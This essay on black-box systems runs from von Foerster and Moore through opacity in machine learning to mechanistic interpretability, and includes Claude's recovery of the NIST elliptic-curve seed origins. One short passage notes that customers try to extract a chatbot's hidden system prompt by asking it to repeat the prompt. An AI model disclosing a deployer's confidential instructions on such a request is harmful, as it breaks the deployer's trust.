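The physicist and cybernetician Heinz von Foerster called a machine trivial if a given input always produces the same output. In a non-trivial machine, the output also depends on an internal state, which earlier inputs may have changed. Such a machine can still be fully determinate, because the same input produces different outputs only when the machine is in different states.

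Suppose a machine has four possible inputs and four possible outputs. A trivial machine is then a list of four answers, and there are 4⁴ = 256 such lists. An experimenter who knows that the machine is trivial can identify it by trying each input once.

For non-trivial machines, von Foerster's count allows one internal state for each of those 256 lists. Four inputs in each of 256 states give 1,024 outputs to fill in, each with four possible values, so there are 4¹⁰²⁴ possibilities, or about 3 × 10⁶¹⁶. This correctly counts the outputs, but a complete machine also needs one of 256 next states for each of the 1,024 combinations of input and state. That gives 1,024¹⁰²⁴ possible tables, about 3.5 × 10³⁰⁸², although many of them describe the same machine with its states renamed.

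Von Foerster used such numbers to argue that outside experiments cannot, in practice, identify a non-trivial machine, but a large number of possibilities does not by itself prevent identification. There are more than 10³⁰⁰ possible strings of a thousand bits, and one can be identified by reading its thousand bits, because each bit rules out half of the remaining possibilities. Whether a machine can be identified depends on how much an experiment can rule out, a question the mathematician Edward Moore answered in 1956.

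Moore showed that an experiment can destroy the evidence it was meant to collect. The machine below has two buttons and a lamp that lights only in state D. The experimenter has the complete table and wants to know which state the machine is in now.

| State now | Lamp | Next state after button 0 | Next state after button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | off | D | C |
| **B** | off | A | C |
| **C** | off | D | D |
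| **D** | on | B | B |

If the lamp is off, the machine may be in A, B or C. Pressing button 0 sends both A and C to D, and no later test can then show which of the two it started in. Pressing button 1 likewise sends both A and B to C. For any given pair of states, some button will tell them apart, yet no sequence of presses on a single machine is certain to identify the starting state. This cannot happen in Kalman's linear systems, where the observer can calculate the effect of known inputs and subtract it.

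A second copy of the machine in the same starting state solves the problem. The experimenter presses 0 on one machine and 1 on the other. If the machines started in A, only the one that received 0 lights up. If they started in B, neither lights up, and if they started in C, both light up. People who study learned models can often easily make such copies by reloading a saved state.

Moore also proved that for any finite experiment on a box, some different machine would have given the same results. For example, someone who presses a switch nine hundred times cannot tell whether it is an ordinary switch or one that will stop working after a thousand presses.

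Knowing something about the inside in advance can remove this obstacle. If the experimenter knows how many states the machine has, and that some sequence of inputs leads from any state to any other, a long enough experiment can identify the machine, except for differences that never affect its outputs. Kalman quotes another of Moore's theorems, that there is a unique smallest machine among all those that no single experiment could distinguish from such a machine. He remarks that this theorem and his own result about linear systems concern the same abstract facts. In both, a complete set of experiments leads to the simplest machine that behaves as observed, and the real box may contain more.

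The testing needed may take far too long. If a language model accepts prompts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of that length. A tester can try only a minute fraction of them, and correct answers to those don't show what the model would do with the rest unless the tester knows something about how it works.

### The clock behind a cryptographic standard

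In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) solved a case in which investigators could see a few outputs and nothing of the process that had made them. Since 2000 the US government's standard for digital signatures has included a set of elliptic curves. As Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains, the curves in question have the form

*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*,

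with arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number. Nearly all values of *b* should be secure, as far as anyone knows, but a designer might in principle find one that weakens the encryption.

The standard guards against this by deriving *b* from a starting number, called a seed, using a hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can aim for a particular result. Anyone could repeat that calculation, but the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation. An official could have tried many seeds until one led to a weak curve. Suspicion grew because, as Cook notes, the agency had put a backdoor in another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

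The best available account of the inside came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee. He recalled hashing a humorous English message, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but could no longer remember the wording or the exact procedure. People tried to guess the message for years without success. In 2023, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for the answer.

Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, describes how Anthropic's Claude model solved the mystery. Claude dropped the story of the message and guessed that the programmer had used one of the random number generators that came with the C programming language in the 1990s. Such a generator is a small determinate machine that, at each step, multiplies its state by a fixed number, adds another, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third. The one Claude guessed has a 48-bit state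 and outputs only part of it.

The first clue was that every 32-bit block in the seeds of some less used curves began with a zero. Anthropic calculated that this would happen by chance only once in 5,810 cases. One of the C functions returns 31 bits at a time, which would leave the first bit of each block as zero. The seeds of the main curves contained smaller fragments of each state, and Claude used a standard algorithm to reconstruct the full states from them. The generator's rule works backwards as easily as forwards, so Claude could then step back to each run's starting state. The starting values were clock readings, in seconds since 1970, from between May 1997 and April 1998.

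Valsorda (2026, *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*) wrote a separate program to check the result. For P-256, a widely used curve, the clock reading was 871,696,354, which is 01:52 UTC on 16 August 1997. The generator produced bytes one at a time, and a program tried each group of twenty as a seed. The published seed was the 1,842nd group.

This success does not contradict Moore, because the investigators did not have to choose among all possible machines. Once they guessed the type of generator, only 2⁴⁸ states remained, and a 160-bit seed contains far more information than is needed to identify one. They also had a strong check on the guess, since a wrong reconstruction would be very unlikely to lead back to a plausible date, let alone for all ten seeds of this kind, and so the outputs were better evidence than the recollection of someone who had been there.

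However, they did not reveal the whole procedure. Valsorda found that the known rules would have accepted roughly twice as many seeds as the standards published. For P-256, the 876th group would also have worked, and nobody knows why the program did not use it. The program may have used the same generator to check candidates and so skipped some numbers, although the gaps are irregular, or a bug may have rejected good candidates half the time.

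Both explanations fit the published seeds about equally well, and a third might too. But the clock readings limit how much harm a deliberate choice could have done. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the NSA could have picked any of them, and any of the first sixteen suitable candidates after each, it would have had about a billion seeds to choose from, or 30 bits of freedom. The best-known proposal for how the agency could have planted a weak curve needed 70 bits, or about a trillion times as many seeds. Valsorda concludes that the finding rules out that proposal completely.

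### One model, different observers

Until October 2026, the process behind the seeds was hidden from everyone outside the agency and looked arbitrary. Anyone can now repeat most of it from a clock reading. The process ended in 1998, so only what observers can see or infer about it has changed. People can also differ in how much they can see or infer at the same time, as they usually do with commercial language models.

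A shop might run a chatbot on a commercial model. Before the customer's first message, the program inserts a system prompt, a set of instructions that the customer normally does not see. If one instruction is to offer a discount only on weekdays, a customer who asks about discounts on Friday and again on Saturday will get different answers. The chatbot looks indeterminate to this customer, but recording the day of the week would make its answers predictable again, in line with Ashby's rule.

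Suppose the shop is comparing two system prompts, one friendly and one brisk, and assigns one at random to each conversation. Even with a record of every past conversation, the customer can't predict which prompt comes next. But the tone of the first reply may reveal it. If it does, the customer can predict the tone of the remaining replies, because the prompt stays the same throughout the conversation.

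A developer can read a chatbot's hidden prompt by opening the file, while customers sometimes try to read it by asking the chatbot to repeat it. The reply may be accurate, but a language model can also produce a plausible prompt that nobody wrote. If several fresh conversations return the same long text word for word, that is better evidence than a single reply, but the customer is still inferring the prompt.

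How much an auditor can see depends on what the company agrees to provide. One auditor might get only a customer account. Another might get a fixed version of the model, the system prompt, control of the random seed and a server with repeatable arithmetic, but not the weights. For that auditor the model is hidden and determinate, like a sealed circuit. A third might get the weights and the prompt, but no record of the random draws behind the replies that customers complained about. That auditor could calculate only how probable each of those replies was.

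The developer can have all of this if the company kept the prompts, seeds and server records. If it did not record which requests shared a batch, even the developer may be unable to reproduce an old reply.

| Observer | What the observer has | Place in the classification |
|---|---|---|
| **Customer** | Messages and replies | Hidden, indeterminate |
| **Auditor with remote access** | A fixed version, the system prompt, control of the seed and repeatable arithmetic | Hidden, determinate |
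| **Auditor with the weights** | Weights and system prompt, but no record of the draws | Readable, indeterminate |
| **Developer with full records** | Weights, system prompt, seeds and server records | Readable, determinate |

One model can therefore occupy all four cells at once. Ashby's point about the calculator applies here because these people mean different things by "the chatbot". The customer means whatever answers on the shop's website, including a prompt that the shop may rewrite overnight. The auditor with remote access has tested one version of the model with one prompt. That auditor could correctly report that the chatbot always gives the same answer to the same question, even though a customer who asks the question twice may get two different answers.

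## Why a network anyone can read may still not be understood

The developer with full records can reproduce any of the chatbot's replies exactly but may still be unable to explain why the chatbot gave it. This is a serious objection to sorting black boxes by observability and determinateness. A neural network with published weights and fixed arithmetic is readable and determinate, so the classification puts it in the same category as the clock with a glass back, even though neural networks are what most people have in mind when they complain about black boxes.

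An image classifier is a simpler test case than a chatbot because it does not sample. Suppose a hospital downloads a network that labels photographs of moles "melanoma" or "harmless". The hospital's software always adds numbers in the same order, so the same photograph always gets the same label. The developer has published all 25 million weights, so anyone can print out every number that led to that label. But a doctor who reads the printout will not learn which features of a particular mole led the network to label it "melanoma".

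A tiny network shows what is missing. It has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each either 0 or 1, and it computes

*a* + *b* − 2 × max(0, *a* + *b* − 1),

where max(0, …) replaces any negative number with zero. The weights are in plain view, but most readers will have to try all four cases to see what the formula does. It gives 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 0 when both are 1. In words, the output is 1 when exactly one input is on. These words add no information to the formula, but they make the network intelligible, meaning that a person can follow the description and use it to predict what the network will do. The hospital has no such description of its mole classifier.

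### Following every step

Philosophers encountered this problem in computer simulations before deep neural networks became common. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* quotes Paul Humphreys, who in 2004 called a simulation epistemically opaque when most of its steps are "not open to direct inspection and verification". *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) starts from Humphreys's 2009 definition, which says that a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that the person could cite to explain the result.

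Opacity in this sense depends on the observer, as observability does, but it concerns what the observer knows as well as what they can inspect. The doctor can inspect every weight of the mole classifier but knows almost nothing that would explain why it assigns a given label. The weights may not even be the relevant elements. Zednik points out that many networks form internal representations of general features, which would explain more but do not correspond neatly to single weights.

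Humphreys attributed opacity to the speed and complexity of the computation, and suggested that a process would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. Suppose the mole classifier does four billion multiplications for each photograph, which is ordinary for such networks. A person checking one multiplication a second, without a break, would need about 127 years to check a single label.

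*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, by Creel, objects that speed is not the problem, because a computer can log its steps for people to read later. The problem is partly the number of steps. But even someone who lived long enough to check them all would know only that each multiplication was correct, not how they combined to produce the label or how much each contributed. Tracing the steps for one photograph also would not explain how the network labels others. A program may have one path that is easy to follow, such as one that leads straight to an error message, while the rest remains obscure.

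Humphreys concluded that when opacity cannot be removed, scientists should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. Creel thinks this conclusion is premature, because there are several kinds of transparency and a user may need only one.

The same difficulty arises outside machine learning. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes it in simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Physicists built these simulations from equations they chose, yet they do not fully understand which features make the simulations succeed or fail.

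### Secrecy, skill and scale

Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of computing, distinguished three forms of opacity in 2016. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, list them as deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy, and the way algorithms operate at the scale of their application. The developer of the mole classifier ended the secrecy about its weights by publishing them, and a doctor who cannot read code could learn to. But no one, including the developer, can understand a computation of this scale. Burrell traced this last form to a mismatch between how machine learning optimises, in a great many dimensions at once, and how people reason.

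Secrecy separates hidden systems from readable ones, and Rudin makes the same distinction when she contrasts secret models with overly complicated ones. Burrell's other two forms of opacity arise only after an observer has gained access, so the question about observability does not cover them.

Creel describes three kinds of knowledge about a program that a skilled person with full access might still lack. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run of the program, including the hardware and data used.

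A person can understand a program's algorithm, its code, or how it runs on a particular machine without understanding the other two. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey calculated the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. They knew which algorithm both were meant to carry out, but they had to compare the results to discover coding errors that nobody in the field had noticed. Cosmic rays can flip single bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons and corrupt the data. Someone who understood the algorithm and the code perfectly could still miss this.

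An engineer who has the weights can trace how each unit of the mole classifier responds to a photograph, so the classifier has some structural transparency, at least if it is small. According to Creel, such networks lack functional transparency. The engineer cannot say what rule the weights implement, or why this network succeeds on a photograph where another fails.

Run transparency is closely related to determinateness. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in the hospital's computer, the same photograph may get a different label, and the classifier will look indeterminate to an engineer who has no record of the run. Creel's run transparency also includes knowing how people collected the data. Scores that predict reoffending often use a defendant's number of past arrests. Where police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, the score reflects that bias, and nobody can find it by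 studying the algorithm or the code alone.

### Why this label, and why these weights

Creel notes that "the algorithm" in a learned model can mean either the procedure that fits the weights or the rule that the fitted weights implement. The developer of the mole classifier knows every line of the fitting procedure.

Two later accounts start from this split, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* summarises both. The philosopher Florian Boge separates opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it learns. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard separates inference opacity, about why a network gives a certain output for a certain input, from training opacity, about why the training data produced the weights it did. The two distinctions are similar but not identical. For example, a doctor might discover part of what the mole classifier learned, that it responds to irregular borders,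 and still be unable to say why it classified a mole with a smooth border as a melanoma.

A readable, determinate network can come out of a hidden, indeterminate training process, so the hospital learns nothing about the training by asking whether the finished classifier is readable and determinate. It can ask the same two questions about the training itself, treating it as a separate system that takes in photographs and a seed and produces weights. If the developer kept the photographs private, that system is hidden. If the arithmetic varied during training, the system is also indeterminate for anyone without a record of the variation.

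Even a complete record of a network's training might not make the training intelligible. Training may have changed a given weight hundreds of thousands of times, and the effect of each batch of photographs on it depended on all the other weights at the time. Training can also be hard to explain for a model that is easy to understand once trained, such as a line that predicts a car's price from the distance driven. If training stopped early, the line's weights may depend on which sales came last. Without a record of the order, nobody could say why the predicted price falls by 0.1 for each kilometre and not by 0.11.

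### Size and the missing summary

Søgaard also examined five features that people blame for the opacity of deep networks: their size, their use of continuous quantities, their nonlinearity, internal values that stand for nothing specific, and training in small successive steps. Of these, size seems the most likely reason people cannot explain a network's outputs. Anyone can use a table of postage rates, even though weight is a continuous quantity and the price is nonlinear, jumping at certain weights. But nobody can keep a decision tree with a million branches in mind, however simple the question at each branch.

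Size alone cannot fully explain why a network is hard to understand, because some very large systems have simple descriptions. A table of the sums of every pair of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 has a million entries, but the rule "add the two numbers" describes it completely. A litre of gas contains far more molecules than any network has weights, yet thermodynamics can describe the gas's bulk behaviour without modelling the molecules.

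In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) compares networks with molecules to argue that complexity alone does not explain why networks are hard to understand. Researchers in mature sciences can usually assign a question to one level, such as the atom or the cell, and describe that level in well-defined terms. Researchers studying a deep network often cannot tell whether a behaviour comes from single units, interactions between layers, the training procedure or the data. Nguyen adds that some of what networks compute may have no short description that people could understand.

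On this view, whether a person can understand a network depends on the length of its shortest adequate description in terms they already know. If the hospital has no short description of its classifier in such terms, either nobody has found one or none exists. The number of weights does not settle which, since an addition table would also look incomprehensible to someone who had never learned to add, even though a short rule produces every entry.

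A more complete description does not help either. In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) recalls a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which cartographers draw a map as large as the empire it depicts, and later generations find it useless. A map is useful because it leaves things out, and the full printout of the mole classifier leaves nothing out. Demichelis writes that nobody can know what the number 0.42 means at neuron 456.

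### What the numbers mean, and what they reveal about disease

Facchini and Termine object that Burrell and Creel still look mainly at a system's inner structure and overlook people who use it for other purposes. They propose three forms of opacity. Access opacity, which covers everything discussed so far, occurs when a person cannot find out where the relevant parts are or what they do. It can affect the training data, the training procedure and the finished model separately. Semantic opacity occurs when a person can locate the stored information, such as the 0.42 at neuron 456, but cannot tell what it means. Link opacity occurs when scientists cannot learn enough from a model about the thing it models, such as its causes, its mechanisms or the laws it obeys.

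The mole classifier can have any of these problems without the others. An engineer might establish exactly which units affect the label, and so have good access, but be unable to name anything in a photograph that those units respond to. Another might find units that clearly respond to irregular borders, but still learn nothing about why some moles with such borders become malignant.

Link opacity differs most from the two questions of the classification because it concerns melanoma as much as the classifier. The skin lesion network discussed earlier relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn. Adding ink to a photograph can change the label such a network gives, but drawing on a patient's skin doesn't cause cancer, so a complete causal account of the network would be a bad account of the disease.

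Facchini and Termine use link opacity to argue against the usual ranking of models from white to black. To a molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease, a decision tree may be as opaque as a deep network, since neither describes the mechanism. Some researchers who study human vision find deep networks more transparent than models made of explicit rules, because a network gives them an idea of how sight could arise from many simple units working together, somewhat as they do in a brain. These cases are convincing evidence against a single ranking. However, the biologist can read the decision tree and predict all its outputs, but still not understand the disease. Calling the tree opaque blurs the distinction between understanding a model and understanding what it models, which a person trying to repair either model would need.

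### Replies to the complaint

Some computer scientists reject the label "black box". Sudmann's *On the Media-political Dimension of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who argued in 1976 that programs are not black boxes, since "we can open them up and look inside". *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, written by certifiers and machine learning researchers in Austria, calls deep networks "glass boxes" instead, because anyone with access can reproduce and analyse every operation.

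This is correct about readability, but *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* says in the same passage that the interactions are too complex for people to understand the decision process as a whole. Newell and Simon's second reason was that people had designed the programs. But nobody designed the weights of the mole classifier, so no designer can tell the doctor what the value at neuron 456 is for.

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that calling a computer system inscrutable is a category error, because somebody built it for a purpose, made choices and assumptions, and judged it good enough to use. Others can examine all of this, along with the system's inputs, outputs and effects. Kroll compares the situation with aviation, where engineers start with properties that must always hold. For example, a pilot's control must always move the right surface on the aircraft, so engineers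 may fit several motors in case one fails. Kroll calls it malpractice for a company to deploy a system without comparable reasons for relying on it.

This is a good answer to a company that uses complexity as an excuse. Kroll gives the example of a lending model that has learned to judge borrowers by the quality of their clothes. Clothing quality may correlate strongly with income, but it does not make anyone creditworthy, and a proper review should reject the model without tracing its arithmetic.

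Kroll's argument shows that people can examine the decision to use a system, but not that they can understand the system itself. Kroll grants that learned systems are generally hard to understand mechanically, and says that understanding them may take careful experiments or new data. Knowing the mole classifier's purpose does not reveal whether it relies on borders or ink. D'Amour and colleagues found that models built for the same purpose, with nearly the same test scores, behaved differently under stress tests. A reviewer has to think of the right test to catch such a difference, and a description of what the model had learned would suggest which tests to try.

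A hospital that wants only correct labels may not need such a description. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* argues that people can establish that an opaque method is reliable without opening it, as they do with many scientific instruments. It recommends that astronomers trust opaque learned methods only where other methods can check the results. The hospital has such a check, because it can compare the classifier's labels with biopsies. If they agree, the hospital can justifiably rely on the classifier for patients and photographs like those in the comparison, whatever the classifier responds to.

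### Understanding the disease through an opaque model

Scientists often want more than correct labels. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that an opaque model can help them understand the world, and that the usual obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models.

Sullivan begins with a simple simulation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Coins of two types lie on a board, and a coin moves to the nearest empty space whenever more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other type. The board ends up segregated, although a coin stays where it is if just 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own type. Anyone can understand this model completely, but understanding it does not by itself explain why real cities are segregated. Researchers also needed evidence that people's preferences about their neighbours affect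 where they move, which the simulation's code could not provide, and they obtained some only years later.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are, in Sullivan's judgment, equally opaque:

| Network | Evidence linking it to the world |
|---|---|
| **One that labels photographs of moles** | Strong: doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer |
| **Deep Patient, which predicts 78 medical problems from health records** | Partial: it seems to rely in part on doctors' decisions to order tests |
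| **One that guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites** | Very weak: it also uses grooming and the way people pose for such pictures |

Shown five pictures of each person, the face network picked out the gay man from a pair of men 91 per cent of the time and the lesbian from a pair of women 83 per cent of the time. Its makers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. Sullivan replies that grooming has nothing to do with prenatal hormones, and that other evidence counts against the theory. Both networks are opaque, so opacity can't explain why the mole network can improve doctors' understanding and the face network cannot.

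The comparison shows that reading the weights cannot replace evidence about the world, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless. Evidence that the appearance of moles is related to cancer supports a network only if the network uses that appearance rather than, for example, ink. Sullivan accepts that scientists must rule out such cases and mentions methods that highlight which parts of an image mattered most, but these methods work by making the network more intelligible. Sullivan also agrees that people could learn little from a system if they knew only its inputs and outputs, and that opacity can prevent them from understanding the model itself.

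*Digging deeper with deep learning?* states the opposing intuition, that scientists can transfer understanding from a model to its target only if they understand the model. Schelling's simulation suggests that this requirement is too strong, because nobody needs to know how the code works to learn from the simulation. But people do know the rule that the coins follow. For the mole classifier, the equivalent would be knowing roughly which features of a mole affect the label. This is far less than an account of every unit, but more than the weights provide by themselves.

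### Whether intelligibility is a third axis

The mole classifier shows that the two questions leave out intelligibility. This is separate from observability, though one proposal treats it as the upper end of observability, reached by seeing more of the system. An observer can already see every number in the classifier, and Borges's map suggests that a useful description would contain less. People can also understand a system without seeing inside it. Someone who sees that the heating comes on below 19 degrees and goes off above 21 can predict what a sealed thermostat will do without knowing whether it contains a metal strip or a chip.

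If intelligibility is separate from observability, it might be a third axis. Each of the four cells does contain systems that are easy to describe and systems that are hard to describe:

| | Easy to describe | Hard to describe |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable, determinate** | A clock with a glass back | The mole classifier |
| **Hidden, determinate** | A thermostat in a sealed case | A company's secret image classifier |
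| **Readable, indeterminate** | A radioactive source with a counter | An open-weight language model that samples |
| **Hidden, indeterminate** | A sealed machine that rolls a die | A commercial chatbot |

A system has no single position on an axis of intelligibility, even for one observer, because how well the observer understands it depends on the question. Observability depends on the observer and determinateness on how the system is described, but once those are fixed, neither changes with the question. An auditor who has the weights, for example, has them whatever the auditor wants to know. But a doctor who discovers that ink changes the classifier's label understands one of its mistakes very well, and may still have no idea how it separates moles without ink.

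Zednik's account fits this better. It adapts the work of David Marr, who studied vision and held that explaining a system means answering several different kinds of question about it. Zednik matches these questions to the people who usually ask them:

| Question | For the mole classifier | Who usually asks |
|---|---|---|
| **What does it do?** | Which photographs get which label? | The person who enters the photographs |
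| **Why does it do that?** | What in the patient or the picture does the label track? | Doctors, patients and regulators |
| **How does it do it?** | Through which intermediate steps? | Developers |
| **Where does it do it?** | On which hardware? | Engineers, and sometimes patients who care which country holds their data |

Zednik notes that people who ask why a network gives the answers it does often need to "look out" at the world instead of into the machine. The example is an old and probably invented story about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of enemy tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. Someone could explain the network's answers by noticing this pattern in the photographs, without reading any of its weights.

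It is therefore better to ask how intelligible a system is to a particular person with a particular question. An explanation that satisfies that person may still be wrong. Kroll warns that explanations can be "just-so" stories that lend credit to a mistaken idea. A patient may accept that the mole was labeled for its irregular border, but if the label really came from the ink in the photograph, that explanation will fail to predict the label when somebody photographs the same mole without the ink.

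The two original questions still determine what evidence a person can get. A doctor can find out whether ink affects the label for one mole, without seeing the weights, by submitting two photographs that differ only in the ink. One trial of each photograph is enough because the classifier is determinate. The developer has to work with the classifier's internals to find out which units respond to the ink and whether switching them off would make its labels for other moles less accurate.

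## Explaining models that are readable and determinate

A developer who looks for the units that respond to ink relies on the classifier being both readable and determinate. Decision trees and linear models, such as the used-car line, are both to anyone with a copy. An open-weight language model is too, if the person running it fixes the order of the arithmetic and turns off sampling.

Reading the simplest of these models is enough to explain their outputs. A clerk can explain a predicted price from the line's two weights, or a refused loan from the questions on the applicant's path through the tree. Mattioli and colleagues mention a forerunner, MYCIN, which applied written rules to help doctors choose antimicrobial drugs and could show them the reasoning behind its advice.

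Nobody wrote the rules in a neural network, so researchers have to work out what its parts do. They trace the calculation for some inputs, form a hypothesis about each part, and test it by changing that part and running the network again. This research is called mechanistic interpretability.

### Tracing and deleting

The tiny network described earlier gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Written out as units, it is

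*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

output = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

Tracing it means writing down the value of each unit for each input. The last column gives the output when the experimenter deletes *h*₂ by holding it at 0.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output | Output without *h*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
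| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The trace suggests that *h*₁ counts the inputs that are on, and that *h*₂ detects when both are on so that the output can cancel the count. If so, deleting *h*₂ should affect only the bottom row, and it does. The output there becomes 2, and the remaining network just counts. Researchers call this kind of deletion ablation. Because the network is determinate, one run before the deletion and one after are enough to show its effect for each input.

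The result depends on what "deleting" means. Some experimenters replace a unit with its average value instead of 0. The average of *h*₂ over the four inputs is 0.25, and holding *h*₂ there gives outputs of −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. All four are now wrong, which could lead someone to think that *h*₂ contributes to the output in every row.

Deletion can also miss a part that matters. Suppose a designer adds a spare unit, *h*₃, identical to *h*₂, and makes the output subtract twice whichever of the two is larger. Deleting either unit alone then leaves the output unchanged, but deleting both makes it wrong in the bottom row.

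Even on such a small problem, opening the network can reveal its method, which the four test inputs cannot. Another network could compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) + max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), which gives the same four outputs by a different method. Each of its units is active only when one particular input is on without the other, so deleting the second unit makes the output wrong when only *x*₂ is on. The difference in method matters for new inputs, because if both inputs are 0.5, the first network gives 1 and the second gives 0.

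### Jobs and parts

Long before anyone built a neural network, biologists explained hearts this way, by working out what the valves and chambers do. Rabiza's 2024 paper on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, connects the study of networks to the new mechanists, a school in the philosophy of science. Two of them describe their approach as "explaining why by explaining how". Another, Stuart Glennan, defined a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through parts that interact according to direct causal laws.

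On this account, researchers first choose which behaviour to explain. They then divide that behaviour into smaller tasks and the system into candidate parts, which Rabiza calls decomposition. In localization, they match each task to the part that performs it. Finally, they may recompose what they have learned into a working model to see whether the parts together produce the behaviour.

A sensible decomposition can fail at localization. A logician might divide "exactly one input is on" into two tests, whether at least one is on and whether both are. In the tiny network, *h*₂ computes the second test, but no unit computes the first, because *h*₁ gives 2 when both inputs are on, where a yes-or-no unit would give 1. The logician's account gets all four outputs right and could be true of another network, but it is false of this one. Rabiza holds that localization commits researchers to showing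 that something in the system performs each job.

Rabiza gives the example of a 2021 study in which Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI explained how InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, detects curves. They labelled the units in its first five layers by what each responded to, grouped similar units into families, and traced the weights between the families. The earliest units respond to simple stripes at a particular angle. These feed units that respond to fragments of lines, which feed units for lines and slight curves, which feed the curve detectors. The team then built a network from scratch using the algorithm they had inferred. This is a harder test than deletion, because an account that omits an essential step will produce a network that does not work.

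A mechanistic explanation has to stop somewhere, and Rabiza notes that it usually stops at components that researchers in a field consider unproblematic. Someone studying curve detectors takes multiplication for granted, although a chip designer would not. Rabiza also thinks that single units are often too small to be useful parts, because their arithmetic seldom shows what they contribute to the whole.

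Rabiza says that a network run under stable conditions has the "deterministic regularity characteristic of genuine mechanisms". Requiring this regularity of all mechanisms seems too strict, since a nerve signal often fails to cross a synapse, and biologists still count synapses as mechanisms. But regularity does let experimenters run far fewer trials, whereas a biologist may need hundreds to establish what one chemical does at a synapse.

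### Facts that guarantee an output

Tracing explains how a model arrives at an output, while a formal explanation consists of facts about the input that guarantee the output, whatever the rest of the input is. Mattioli and colleagues describe one type, the abductive explanation, as a minimal set of facts sufficient for the model to predict a class. "Minimal" means that dropping any one fact would lose the guarantee.

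Suppose a lender using a decision tree first checks whether an applicant earns more than £30,000, and refuses anyone who does not. The lender then checks whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past year, and approves anyone who has not. It checks whether the rest have a guarantor, and approves only those who do. An applicant who earns £40,000, has missed no payments and has a guarantor gets the loan after two checks.

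The salary and the clean payment record together guarantee approval, though neither does so alone. The salary and the guarantor together are also enough, since an applicant with both would get the loan even after missing payments. Tracing this applicant's path through the tree would not reveal the second explanation, because that path does not include the test for a guarantor.

A program can find these sets by starting with every fact about the applicant and trying to drop them one by one. Each time, it uses a logic solver to check whether any possible applicant could share the remaining facts but get a different verdict. If not, the program drops the fact. Trying to drop the guarantor first leads to the first explanation, and trying to drop the payment record first leads to the second. Mattioli and colleagues cite work that uses such a solver on random forests, which are collections of decision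 trees that vote.

The solver needs a readable model because its guarantee covers applicants whom nobody has tested. An outsider could reach the same guarantee for this small tree by submitting all eight combinations of answers, but with thirty yes-or-no questions there would be more than a billion combinations to submit. The model must also be determinate. If the lender approved some applicants by tossing a coin, no set of facts could guarantee their approval, and the solver could guarantee only a probability.

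According to Mattioli and colleagues, such guarantees distinguish formal explanations from surrogate models, most of which are not proven to match the original model. But an explanation with this guarantee may not be informative. When only the first input of the exactly-one network is on, neither input's value is enough on its own to determine the output, so the only formal explanation repeats the whole input. For the mole classifier, a minimal set might be thousands of scattered pixels, because the guarantee has to hold even if the remaining pixels have colours that no photograph of skin would contain. The solver's task also becomes harder as models grow, and no known method is fast in every case.

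### Small networks that people have taken apart

The standard example of a successfully traced network dates from 2023. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. This is clock arithmetic with 113 hours on the dial. They found that the network had learned to do this using trigonometry, without anyone programming a method into it.

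The same method works on an ordinary clock. The network represents each number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which give the position of a clock hand. On a 12-hour dial, *w* can be 30 degrees. It combines two numbers through the identity

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

and a matching one for the sine. Then it gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct. For 8 + 7, the right answer, 3, scores 1. But the neighbouring answers, 2 and 4, score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close.

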